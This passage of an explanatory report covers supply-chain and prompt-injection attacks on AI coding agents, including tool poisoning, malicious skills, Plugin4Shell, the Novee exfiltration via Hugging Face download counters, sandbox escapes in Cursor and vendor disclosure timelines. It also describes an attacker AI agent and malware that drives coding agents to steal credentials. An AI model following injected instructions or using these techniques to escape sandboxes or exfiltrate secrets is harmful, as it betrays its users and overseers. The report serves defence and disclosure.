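
Plate (2026), a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, judged the release's overall impact to be low. He explained that OpenClaw is not malicious and that the script did not start OpenClaw's background service (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

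### From one credential to every user

The attacker could have published something much worse. A registry such as npm cannot distinguish a thief with a valid token from the package's maintainers. It accepts the new version and delivers it to everyone who installs or updates the package. An install script then runs with the user's permissions before they start the program. The victims need not have used Claude or visited Cline's repository.

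The script that installed OpenClaw could instead have collected passwords from the same machines. Developers' machines often hold credentials for other repositories and packages, so an attacker could use credentials stolen from the first victims to publish more malicious releases.

Cline's editor extension was a larger target. Khan puts its installations at five million, and editors can install updates automatically. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for such extensions, tie publishing tokens to a publisher rather than to a single extension, so the tokens in the nightly job could also publish the main version of Cline. Cline had replaced both tokens correctly on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised releases in either store.

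Cline no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens. It publishes through GitHub Actions with a short-lived identity, and each version carries a signed record of the source code and workflow run that produced it. Plate says the attacker apparently used an old token to bypass a similar process, so maintainers also have to disable publishing with tokens. Users can treat the sudden absence of a signed record as a warning.

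A signed record would not expose every attack of this kind. If malicious packages from the cache had altered a release inside the nightly job, the record would still correctly list Cline's own workflow as the source. Removing the shared cache from release jobs prevents this attack.

### Which repositories are exposed

In 10,792 repositories that use AI in their workflows, Wang and colleagues scanned 13,392 workflows for paths by which an outsider's text could reach an AI action's prompt and then cause an effect. After manual review, they judged 496 workflows in 440 repositories exploitable, about 4 percent of both. Another 362 workflows had such a path but effectively restricted who could start the job.

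The rate varied greatly from one action to another:

| Action | Workflows using it | Exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| codex-action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

Of these four, only the first two have a built-in control over who can start them. Ai-inference sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, so it is not an agent. The danger comes from later steps that put the answer into a command. Wang and colleagues examined workflow files and did not measure how often the models followed injected instructions, so the differences do not show that one company's model is safer than another's.

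"Exploitable" also covers a wide range of harm. About 79 percent of the 496 workflows could make changes on GitHub, but that includes changes as minor as attaching a wrong label. About 62 percent could run a shell command or another tool.

The scan could have missed some dangerous workflows. It traced text that a workflow copies into the prompt, so it would probably miss a workflow that passes the agent only an issue's number and has it fetch the text with a tool. Wang and colleagues recommend this setup, as long as the agent can fetch the text only through tightly limited commands. Yet the Anthropic workflow in RyotaK's attack also passed only the issue number, and Claude fetched the malicious text itself. The scan also didn't cover flaws inside the actions, such as the check that accepted any bot. Of the 362 protected workflows, 306 relied only on the action's own restrictions, so one such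 flaw could expose many of them.

*GitInject* (2026) ran eleven attacks on real GitHub workflows in disposable repositories, using agents from four AI providers. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack in the configurations tested. The most serious attacks exploited how GitHub's standard checkout action, which copies a repository to the runner, stores credentials there. Because the researchers chose the configurations, the results do not measure how common these weaknesses are.

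An attacker can steal a credential from an agent job with the same steps as in the planted bug report attack, but a pipeline offers two more ways to complete them. A job with no useful credential may share a cache with a job that has one, and even if the model cannot run commands, a later step may act on its output.

A private repository that only employees can use normally keeps strangers' text out, although an employee could still paste some in. An agent that reviews pull requests from forks under GitHub's default rules can't leak stored secrets because it has no access to them. The maintainers' public bug-sorting agent has to read strangers' reports, so its safety depends on which credentials and tools the job has and where its output goes.

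## How do plugins, skills and tool servers bring attacks in?

Developers extend their coding agents with plugins, skills and tool servers that other people wrote, much as they use other people's libraries in their software. If an attacker controls one of these components, installing it makes the attacker's text or code part of the agent, so the attacker does not have to wait for the agent to read a planted bug report.

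### What a user installs

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. It may run on the user's machine or on another company's computers. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, such as preparing a release, often with scripts for the agent to run. A plugin bundles several such components. According to GitHub (2026), a plugin for Copilot's command-line program can contain MCP servers, skills, further agents and hooks. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session.

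Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs outside a sandbox with all of the user's permissions. A skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user approved the plugin's installation but did not separately approve any of these steps.

An attacker can now also reach users of several agents with one plugin, without repackaging it for each. In August 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packages of skills and MCP servers. Developers previously had to package the same components separately for each agent, as *GitHub Agent Plugins 1.0* explains.

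### Instructions in a tool's description

The tool definitions that the harness puts into the prompt include a description of each MCP tool, which the server's author writes.

Suppose the maintainers connect their bug-sorting agent to an MCP server that translates foreign-language reports. The server's author has written in the tool's description that every public reply must include the contents of a certain settings file. The model processes that instruction in every session, even if all the reports are in English and it never calls the translation tool. If it complies, it uses its ordinary file and reply tools to open the file and publish the contents. Requiring approval for each translation would not prevent this, because no translation takes place.

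This attack is called tool poisoning. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) suggests checking a tool's description and letting users see what they are adding. A user who sees only the name "translate" cannot notice the extra sentence.

The server's author can also wait until the maintainers have read a harmless description and approved the server, then replace the description with a poisoned one. A harness can detect this by storing the approved description and asking for approval again when the text changes. But if the server runs on someone else's computers, its owner can change what the tool does without changing the description, and the harness would not detect it.

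A poisoned description can also interfere with a tool from another server, which researchers call shadowing. The translation tool's description might claim that the team's email tool works only if each message goes to an extra address. The email server is genuine, so the maintainers could inspect it carefully and find nothing wrong. Jin and colleagues cite MCP-SafetyBench, a set of tests on real MCP servers, which found that tasks with several servers and several turns create risks that isolated injection tests miss. Connecting only the servers a task needs reduces opportunities for interference.

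Some extensions contain malicious code. A skill might be labeled a calculator while its script gives an attacker remote control of the machine. The model can inspect that script before running it, but a hook or a local MCP server can start without any decision by the model.

### How often agents follow malicious skills

Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 hostile skill files on two coding agents in August 2026. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that exploitation succeeded 95.5 to 96.1 percent of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6 to 74.0 percent of the time on Qwen Code.

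Success was less frequent on SkillInject, another set of tests. Vaughan (2026), in *ClawSentry*, writes that the best models now resist its obvious injections but still follow many whose harm depends on the context. ClawSentry is a monitor that reviews new packages and checks an agent's tool calls. The attack success rates for the context-dependent injections, in percent, were as follows:

| Agent and model | Without ClawSentry | With ClawSentry |
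|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 39.55 | 2.61 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 39.86 | 8.40 |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 53.91 | 14.29 |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-2.7 | 37.60 | 10.85 |
| Kimi CLI, K2.5 | 27.74 | 6.82 |

Claude Code ran with other companies' models in this test, so its rows don't measure Claude's resistance. The OpenAI models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. An attacker who studied ClawSentry would probably do better than the right-hand column suggests, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks did against other defences.

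These rates are much higher than recent results for injections in web pages and emails. One likely reason is that an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside data does not help much when the user has installed the instructions on purpose. The rates may not apply to poisoned MCP descriptions, which are only supposed to explain what a tool does. They also don't account for the earlier step of persuading someone to install the skill.

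### Configuration files

An agent can pick up standing instructions from a repository without the user installing anything. Many coding agents load a configuration file from the project's folder. Maintainers use this file to describe how to build the software or which conventions to follow. If an attacker can change the file, the agent may treat the attacker's text as the maintainers' instructions.

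Pillar Security describes one such attempt by hackerbot-claw, an AI agent that attacked popular GitHub repositories. One repository used Claude Code to review pull requests, and hackerbot-claw replaced the project's configuration file with hostile instructions. Claude Code detected the injection and refused it within 82 seconds. Pillar calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack at the moment of execution.

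In another part of the campaign, malicious code was already running on the victim's machine and used coding agents to search it. After breaking into the build pipeline of Trivy, a security scanner, the attacker published a malicious VS Code extension. The extension started whichever coding agents it could, including Claude, Codex, Gemini and Copilot, with their most permissive settings, and prompted them to collect the developer's login keys.

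### Plugin4Shell

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where the agent can fetch each plugin, often from a git repository that the plugin's author controls. The author could change the code after the marketplace reviews it, so the marketplace can pin the plugin to a particular commit by its hash, a 40-character string that git calculates from the commit's contents. Different contents produce a different hash, so the agent should install exactly the code that the marketplace reviewed.

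On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR, also known as Air Security, published a way around this in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but never checked which commit they had received. On the first three agents, the attack works like this:

1. A marketplace reviews a harmless version of a plugin and pins its hash.
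2. Whoever controls the plugin's repository creates a branch whose name is that same hash. The branch contains different code, and the attacker makes it the repository's default.
3. The agent copies the repository and tells git to check out the hash. Git finds both a commit and a branch that match, and picks the branch.
4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports a successful installation of the pinned version.

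Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, then checked out "FETCH_HEAD", git's name for whatever it fetched last. If an attacker gave the default branch that name, git again checked out the branch instead of the fetched commit.

The fix takes one line of code. The agent compares the hash of the checked-out commit with the pin and stops if they differ. This check has to be in the agent because the marketplace has no control over the user's machine, where git chooses between the branch and the commit.

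AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because of automatic updates. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, using the same faulty checkout. When the marketplace changes the pin to a newer version, the attacker's code can reach everyone who already has the plugin. An attacker can prompt that change by submitting a harmless update, whose hash they know before the marketplace pins it. The attacker's code then has the same access to the company's systems and data as the employee who runs the agent.

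The hash version of the attack needs a branch name of 40 hexadecimal characters, which GitHub rejects but Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow. Most of the risk in the first three agents therefore comes from plugins hosted outside GitHub, but Help Net Security does not report how many of those there are. A ban on hash-like names would not block a branch called FETCH_HEAD.

The four vendors responded differently:

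| Agent | Response | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix on 17 June | 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub pointed to its ban on hash-like branch names | None found by 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix a product it was retiring | None planned |

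Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), published on 6 October, reports no sign of a Copilot fix on the vendors' public pages as of 27 September. It also says that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 do not mention the change, so a user who updates only for announced security fixes could have missed it.

GitHub's answer covers only plugins in GitHub repositories. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' reply that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's instructions for Copilot's command-line program support this with an example that adds a marketplace from GitLab. A rule on GitHub's servers therefore cannot protect every Copilot user, though the example doesn't show whether GitLab permits hash-like branch names.

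Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. Antigravity doesn't have this flaw because it doesn't pin plugins, so it also lacks the protection that pinning was meant to provide. People who keep using Copilot or Gemini CLI can reduce the risk by limiting who can add plugin sources and checking where the pinned repositories are hosted.

### Look-alike and hijacked skills

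To use Plugin4Shell, an attacker must first control a repository whose plugin people install. One way to do this is to publish something useful. AIR tested this with a skill advertised as building landing pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars (users' public bookmarks) and promoted it with an Instagram ad. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe. AIR claims it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The skill collected only users' email addresses.

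Criminals have used a similar approach on skills.sh, a public registry run by the software company Vercel. They uploaded copies of real skills under slightly misspelled names, waited for people to install them, and then changed the copies to steal credentials. Zenity Labs, which discovered the campaign, counted more than 1.7 million installs for one family of these skills. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that this figure counts downloads, not victims.

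Attackers can also take over a repository that people already trust. When a developer renames their GitHub account, the old name becomes available, and an attacker can register it, recreate the repository at its old address and receive all future requests for the skill (CraftedSignal, 2026). One study found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories vulnerable to this attack. The most popular skill had over 2,000 downloads.

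GitHub prevents some of these takeovers by permanently retiring the names of popular repositories. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) acknowledges that repositories below a certain level of use remain at risk, because retiring every old name would inconvenience legitimate users.

AIR reports much larger figures in research it calls SkillJacking, with 925 hijacked skills that had reached 134,000 agents. Help Net Security's coverage doesn't explain how AIR identified hijacked skills or counted agents. It describes the skills as already hijacked but also presents the research as AIR's demonstration of a takeover, so it is unclear how many of the 925 skills malicious attackers had taken over.

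AIR has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter. It announced that companies using them were safe from Plugin4Shell. The Hacker News (2026) had already advised scepticism about the 26,000 figure, which came from AIR alone while it was launching the marketplace, and the same caution applies to the 134,000 figure.

SkillJacking and Plugin4Shell may combine less often than AIR implies. AIR claims that together they prove a complete attack, in which someone takes over a trusted repository and then defeats the pin. Each part is plausible, but if the hijacked skills were on GitHub, like those open to the renaming attack, GitHub would reject the branch with a hash-like name that the attacker needs for Claude Code, Codex or Copilot.

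### What review, signing and pinning establish

Marketplaces can review a component, its publisher can sign it, and the agent can pin it. Each gives the user different information:

| Check | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A person or scanner accepted one version | What the reviewer missed, and what later versions contain |
| Signature | Someone with the publisher's key approved this content | Whether the publisher is honest and still controls the key |
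| Pin, with the result verified | The installed files match a particular commit | Whether the files are safe, and what they will fetch later |

If the criminals had signed their look-alike skills, the signatures could have shown that the publisher was not the original developer, but only to users who knew which publisher to expect. Pinning a version would have kept existing users on the harmless early version, but a new user who pinned the later version would have received the malicious code.

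Review is the only one of these checks meant to determine whether a component is safe, and scanners produce widely different results. CraftedSignal reports an analysis of 238,180 skills in which the share that failed ranged from 3.79 to 41.93 percent, depending on the scanner. If every scanner had examined every skill, the strictest would have rejected about 100,000 and the most lenient about 9,000, so at least one of them would have been wrong about tens of thousands. The analysis also found working credentials for services such as NVIDIA and Gemini inside published skills, which a basic review should catch.

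Even a careful review covers only the files in the package. A skill can direct the agent to a web page for further instructions, and the page's owner can change those instructions after the review without altering the skill's hash or signature. The Hacker News therefore recommends checking what a skill links to as well as what it contains, and checking again when anything changes. An MCP server on another company's computers is even harder to review, because the user may never see its code.

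The effect of written instructions also depends on the model that reads them. Yang and colleagues' hostile skill files succeeded much more often on Gemini CLI than on Qwen Code, so a reviewer who reads an entire skill still cannot be sure what a particular agent will do with it. To limit the harm, the user has to restrict what the component can access while it runs. Red Hat's account suggests that Claude Code does not restrict plugins in this way.

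## How are flaws in coding agents reported, judged and patched?

Researchers who find a way to attack a coding agent usually follow coordinated disclosure, which starts with a private report to the vendor. The vendor's staff try to reproduce the attack, decide whether it is in scope (whether the company treats such attacks as flaws in its product) and score its severity. If they accept the report, developers write and release a fix. The vendor may also publish an advisory listing the affected versions and obtain a CVE identifier so that security software can recognise the flaw. The researcher usually publishes the details last.

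Software companies have long handled ordinary bugs this way. With coding agents, vendors and researchers often disagree about whether a flaw is in scope, because many attacks begin with a prompt injection, which no vendor claims to prevent completely.

### Check Point's reports on Claude Code

Some flaws in agents fit the usual process well. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three that Check Point found in Claude Code. All three involved a settings file that Claude Code loads from the repository so that a team can share settings. Anyone who can change the repository can change this file.

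- **Hooks.** The file could define a command to run at the start of each session. Once the user agreed to trust the folder, the command ran without a further question, although the trust prompt had mentioned executing files only "with your permission". Anthropic added a clearer warning to the prompt.
- **MCP servers.** The new warning also covered the commands that start a project's MCP servers. But the repository could turn on a setting that approved those servers automatically, and the commands then ran before the user had answered the prompt. Anthropic made the servers wait for approval whatever the repository's settings (CVE-2025-59536).
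- **API key.** The file could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the trust prompt, and every request contained the user's API key. Anthropic now delays all requests until the user accepts (CVE-2026-21852).

The stolen key gave free use of Claude and access to files that a whole team shared. Anthropic's service blocked downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to copy a file and then downloading the copy.

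Anthropic released the three fixes 36, 19 and 61 days after the flaws were reported, and published an advisory or CVE record within 24 days of each fix. Check Point waited until 25 February 2026 to publish the details, five weeks after the last of these notices. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* gives severity scores of 8.7 for the hooks and MCP flaws and 5.3 for the API key flaw.

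These flaws were easy to judge because they did not involve the model. A given settings file produced the same result every time, the cause was in the harness, and users could fix the flaws by updating.

### Reproducing an attack that sometimes fails

A prompt injection may work in one run and fail in the next. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20 percent of runs and the vendor's staff try it five times. All five attempts have about a 33 percent chance of failing (0.8^5), so the staff could close a genuine report as impossible to reproduce.

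Testing a fix poses the same difficulty. If the patched agent resists the attack 20 times in a row, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because an attack with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Researchers can help by stating how many attempts they made and which model, version and settings they used.

If the flaw is in the harness, the vendor's staff can test for it without the model. They send the harmful tool call directly to the harness and check whether it runs. The result should be the same every time, and they can repeat the test on every later release.

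It can also be unclear who is responsible for a flaw. In a typical attack, the model follows instructions in a stranger's text, the harness runs the command, and the user has supplied an access token with broad permissions. Changing any of these might have stopped the attack, so the vendor and the user can reasonably disagree about whether the user's configuration or the vendor's defaults were at fault.

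Advisories also identify a flaw by software version, which usually means the version of the harness. If a vendor changes only the model, an attack may start or stop working while the version number stays the same. A list of affected versions therefore cannot accurately describe a flaw that depends on the model. Hacktron's attack on GitHub Copilot, for example, depended on which model Copilot selected.

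### Three rounds of fixes in Claude Code

Elad Meged of Novee Security avoided the argument about users' settings by attacking the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on their own repositories. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged used the default configurations. He first disclosed his findings in late July 2026 and presented the full attacks at Black Hat in August.

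*Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on a talk, describes three attacks on Claude Code. The second and third each got around Anthropic's response to the previous attack.

The first was against claude-code-action, the version that runs in GitHub's pipelines. With nobody to approve commands, Anthropic had to allow some in advance, including git push, which sends changes to another copy of a repository. The action also ran 23 checks for ways to smuggle a second command into an allowed one. Meged instead used a git push option that names the program that will receive the changes. If the destination is the local folder, git starts that program on the same machine. The checks treated the option as harmless text, so anyone who could open an issue could run a program on the runner and steal all the workflow's secrets. Anthropic removed git push and most other shell commands from the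 default settings.

Meged's second attack used commands that Claude Code considered read-only. Claude Code ran more than 40 of these without approval, and a separate, shorter list restricted some of them to the project folder. Both lists included cat, which prints a file, but the shorter one omitted tac, which prints a file's lines in reverse order, so the agent could use tac to read any file on the runner.

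Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it intends the product to withstand, and that it had never meant the restriction as a security barrier. It added that it would be interested in a way to steal data or gain privileges. Meged then had the agent read the job's secrets, and an Anthropic reporting option copied them into the job's summary on GitHub. Anthropic blocked that leak.

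The agent could still read the secrets, so Meged needed another way to send them out. Claude Code's web tool asks the user before it fetches most addresses, but it didn't ask for about 98 approved sites, so that agents could look up documentation. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see how often people have downloaded it. Requesting a model's configuration file is enough to raise the download count.

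Meged created 64 repositories on Hugging Face, one for each character that might appear in the secret. An injected prompt made the agent request a file from the repository that matched the secret's first character, and Meged checked which repository's counter had risen. He repeated this for each following character. Since 64 is 2^6, each request carried six bits, and a 40-character secret would take 40 requests. The agent never had to upload anything to the site.

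This flaw became CVE-2026-54316. According to OSV's *Claude Code* (2026), it arose because Anthropic had approved the whole site, including pages that an attacker controls, and it affected versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official CVE record, shows that GitHub reserved the number on 12 June and published the record on 23 June. GitLab's *Claude Code* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 June, so users had more than a month to update before Meged's disclosure.

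The three patches took Anthropic about three months. Witts reports that all of Meged's vulnerabilities now have fixes, but the attendee's notes describe the second patch only as blocking a way for data to get out, and mention no fix that stops the agent from reading files outside the project. Microsoft (2026) also found that claude-code-action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted text from GitHub.

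### One flaw, several scores

OSV gives CVE-2026-54316 a score of 6.0 under version 4 of CVSS, while Red Hat's *Claude Code* (2026) gives it a draft score of 5.3 under version 3.1. Both scores reflect a serious loss of confidentiality and no other damage. They differ partly because the two versions use different formulas.

Version 3.1 adds a number for impact to a number for how easy the attack is, then rounds up to one decimal place. For Red Hat's assessment the calculation is

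impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.62

The four factors after 8.22 mean that the attack works over a network (0.85), depends on special conditions (0.44), needs no account on the target (0.85) and requires a user to do something (0.62). The total is 5.22, which rounds up to 5.3.

In an unattended pipeline no user has to do anything, so the last factor becomes 0.85 and the score rises to 5.9. If the scorer also decides that the attack needs no special conditions, 0.44 becomes 0.77 and the score rises to 7.5. The score differs in all three cases even though the code is the same, so a company that runs Claude Code in a pipeline should recalculate the score for its own setup before deciding how urgently to update.

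### The command list that Gemini CLI did not enforce

Google's run-gemini-cli action approved every tool call automatically. Google used it to sort new issues in Gemini CLI's own repository, which has over 100,000 stars, and relied on two protections.

Even after the secrets were removed from the environment of the commands the agent ran, those commands could still read the secrets from the program that had started them, as in the Comment and Control attack on GitHub Copilot.

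The workflow also listed the only two commands the agent was supposed to run, one for printing text and one for viewing an issue. Gemini CLI checked this list when it set up the shell tool, but not when the agent ran commands. So a stranger's issue could make the agent run any command, steal the secrets and gain permission to change the repository's code.

Google's advisory covers a second attack route. On a developer's machine, Gemini CLI prompts the developer to decide whether to trust a folder before it loads the folder's settings. In a pipeline, it trusted every folder automatically, including one that contained a stranger's pull request. Novee told The Hacker News (2026) that an attacker's settings could run commands on the host before the agent's sandbox started.

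OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 April 2026 and gives it the maximum score of 10.0. Google changed both behaviours in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of the action. These versions restrict the agent's commands even when it approves its own tool calls, and they require a pipeline to trust a folder explicitly. According to the advisory text that Mondoo reproduces, pipelines that relied on automatic trust will not load the project's settings until maintainers update those pipelines.

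Novee and Pillar Security both found the problem. HackRead's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* reports that Pillar told Google on 16 April about a similar attack on another Google repository and demonstrated it on Gemini CLI four days later. Google released the patches within eight days of Pillar's first report.

The flaw had no CVE number when The Hacker News covered it in April, but a 29 June notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) identifies it as CVE-2026-12537. Until the number existed, security software that looks only for CVEs could not have reported the flaw, although software that reads GitHub's advisories could.

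### OpenAI's change to its own workflow

Meged's attack on OpenAI exploited a workflow for finding duplicate issues. One run of Codex read a stranger's issue and classified it. Ordinary software checked the classification, and a second run, which held a GitHub token, applied the label. OpenAI had kept the token away from the run that read untrusted text, as most security advice recommends.

But both runs used the same folder. Codex loads a file called AGENTS.md from that folder as standing instructions, and an injected issue could make the first run write that file. The classification itself was valid, so it passed its check. The second run, which had access to the token, then followed the attacker's instructions.

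According to the attendee's notes, the first run had no tools, but it wrote a file, so it must have kept some way to change the folder. OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects.

This flaw shows why it can be difficult to describe a fix by version number. Most of OpenAI's changes were to its own workflow, so another company with a similar workflow would have to make the same changes itself. Updating Codex would protect the instruction file but would not separate the jobs.

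### GhostApproval

All three vendors in the Novee cases made changes. Six vendors that received reports of another attack, GhostApproval, disagreed about whether it was a flaw.

Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a repository containing a symbolic link that looks like a settings file. The link points to a file outside the project, such as the list of keys that can log in to the developer's machine. The project includes instructions for the agent to add a line containing the attacker's key to the settings file. If the agent follows the link, it adds the key to the login list instead, and the attacker can log in if the machine accepts remote connections.

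Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf edited the file before offering the user a chance to undo the change. Augment edited it without asking for approval. Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Claude Code showed approval prompts, but these named the link instead of the file it led to. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified the real file, but the prompt named only "project_settings.json".

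Amazon, Google and Cursor treated this as a flaw and fixed it. Augment and Cognition, which makes Windsurf, acknowledged the reports but had announced no fix when Wiz published on 8 July 2026, more than four months after contacting them.

Anthropic rejected the report within a day, replying, "This falls outside our current threat model." It argued that the user had agreed to trust the folder and then approved the edit. This argument has some merit, since trusting a hostile folder is dangerous anyway. Datadog Security Labs showed that accepting a project in Claude Code or Codex could be enough to start an attacker's program, even without a symbolic link.

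Wiz replied that people cannot give informed consent if the prompt names the wrong file. This objection is strong because the prompt exists to let the user judge that particular edit, and the harness can easily check where a link leads before prompting. Anthropic's argument also would not apply to Amazon Q, Windsurf or Augment, which changed the file without waiting for approval. Wiz sells software that detects this attack, so it has a commercial interest, but readers can check its reasoning without relying on its figures.

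The two companies also disagree about when Claude Code changed. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onward follow the link and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that, after an internal review, it had released the warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. Yet Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Both accounts can be true if the original warning did not cover the case that Wiz tested.

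### DuneSlide

Cursor accepted Wiz's report but at first rejected a similar one from Cato AI Labs. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two ways an injected prompt could make Cursor's agent escape its sandbox.

Cursor's sandbox let a command write to the folder it ran in. This was normally the project folder, but the model could choose another one, and the sandbox then allowed writing there too. An attacker could get the agent to choose the folder that contained the sandbox program and overwrite the program, so that later commands would run without a sandbox (CVE-2026-50548).

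The other flaw, CVE-2026-50549, involved symbolic links. Cursor normally followed a link to check whether its target was inside the project. If it could not determine the target, for example because it lacked permission to read a folder in the target's path, it checked the link's own location instead. It would then allow an edit through a link inside the project, even if the target file was outside.

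Cato reported both flaws on 19 February 2026. Cursor rejected them four days later because its threat model did not cover the misuse of MCP servers, even ordinary ones such as the one for the project-tracking service Linear. But both flaws were in protections that should have limited the agent wherever the injection came from, and Ravia's injection could also come from a web search. A vendor can still reasonably exclude some damage that servers cause, because it cannot vouch for every server its users connect. Cato appealed to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports.

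Cursor included both fixes in version 3.0, released on 2 April. Ravia does not describe the new code, but the causes of the flaws suggest that the sandbox should ignore a folder that the model chooses outside the project, and that Cursor should refuse an edit if it cannot determine where a link leads.

INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists a CVSS version 3 score of 9.8 for CVE-2026-50548 in Cursor and says the attack needs "no user interaction beyond a benign prompt". A flaw can score that high only if the scorer counts such a prompt as no interaction. Red Hat did count user interaction when it gave CVE-2026-54316 in Claude Code a 5.3, so the gap between the two scores partly reflects different treatment of a user's ordinary request. About half of the gap reflects the greater damage from the Cursor flaw, which gave the attacker control of the machine.

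Wiz and Cato both cite CVE-2026-50549, although in Wiz's attack the link is already in the repository and in Cato's the agent creates it. Both say the fix is in version 3.0, but Wiz dates it to 5 June and Cato to 2 April. The fix was probably released on 2 April, since 5 June is also when the CVE appeared.

### The cases compared

The table's dates for BeyondTrust's Codex finding come from a blog, Clawdbytes (2026), and some of its dates for Comment and Control come from another blog, VibeCodeHQ. Both are weaker sources than an advisory or the researcher's own timeline. The GhostApproval rows use Wiz's timeline, except for the date of Cursor's fix. "Unknown" means the date or identifier is not established, and "none" means the vendor had not issued one.

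| Case | Reported | Fixed | Details published | CVE | Advisory or notice | Vendor's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, hooks (Check Point) | 21 Jul 2025 | 26 Aug 2025 | 25 Feb 2026 | Unknown | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, 29 Aug 2025 | Accepted |
| Claude Code, MCP approval (Check Point) | 3 Sep 2025 | 22 Sep 2025 | 25 Feb 2026 | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE record, 3 Oct 2025 | Accepted |
| Claude Code, API key (Check Point) | 28 Oct 2025 | 28 Dec 2025 | 25 Feb 2026 | CVE-2026-21852 | CVE record, 21 Jan 2026 | Accepted |
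| Claude Code, git push (Novee) | Unknown | Unknown | Jul–Aug 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Accepted |
| Claude Code, file reading (Novee) | Unknown | Exit closed, date unknown | Jul–Aug 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Out of scope until Novee showed data theft |
| Claude Code, download counter (Novee) | Unknown | By 23 Jun 2026 | Jul–Aug 2026 | CVE-2026-54316 | GHSA-fg94-h982-f3mm, 17 Jun 2026 | Accepted |
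| Gemini CLI (Novee, Pillar) | 16 Apr 2026 (Pillar), unknown (Novee) | By 24 Apr 2026 | Apr 2026, more in Aug | CVE-2026-12537 | GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, 24 Apr 2026 | Accepted, score 10.0 |
| OpenAI's issue workflow (Novee) | Unknown | Unknown | Jul–Aug 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Workflow changed |
| GhostApproval, Amazon Q | 5 Mar 2026 | 27 May 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | CVE-2026-12958 | 2026-047-AWS, date unknown | Accepted |
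| GhostApproval, Antigravity | 26 Feb 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | Pending in July | Unknown | Accepted |
| GhostApproval, Cursor | 27 Feb 2026 | 2 Apr 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | CVE-2026-50549 | CVE record, 5 Jun 2026 | Accepted |
| GhostApproval, Claude Code | 14 Feb 2026 | Disputed | 8 Jul 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Out of scope |
| GhostApproval, Augment | 12 and 14 Feb 2026 | Not by 8 Jul 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Acknowledged |
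| GhostApproval, Windsurf | 2 Mar 2026 | Not by 8 Jul 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Acknowledged |
| DuneSlide, Cursor (Cato) | 19 Feb 2026 | 2 Apr 2026 | 1 Jul 2026 | CVE-2026-50548 and 50549 | CVE records, 5 Jun 2026 | Rejected, then accepted |
| Comment and Control | Oct 2025 (Anthropic), Feb 2026 (GitHub), unknown (Google) | By Nov 2025 (Google), unknown (others) | 15 Apr 2026 | None | None | Bounties from all three |
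| Plugin4Shell | Unknown | By 17 Jun 2026 (Claude Code), by 12 Aug (Codex) | 17 Sep 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Fixed by two vendors of four |
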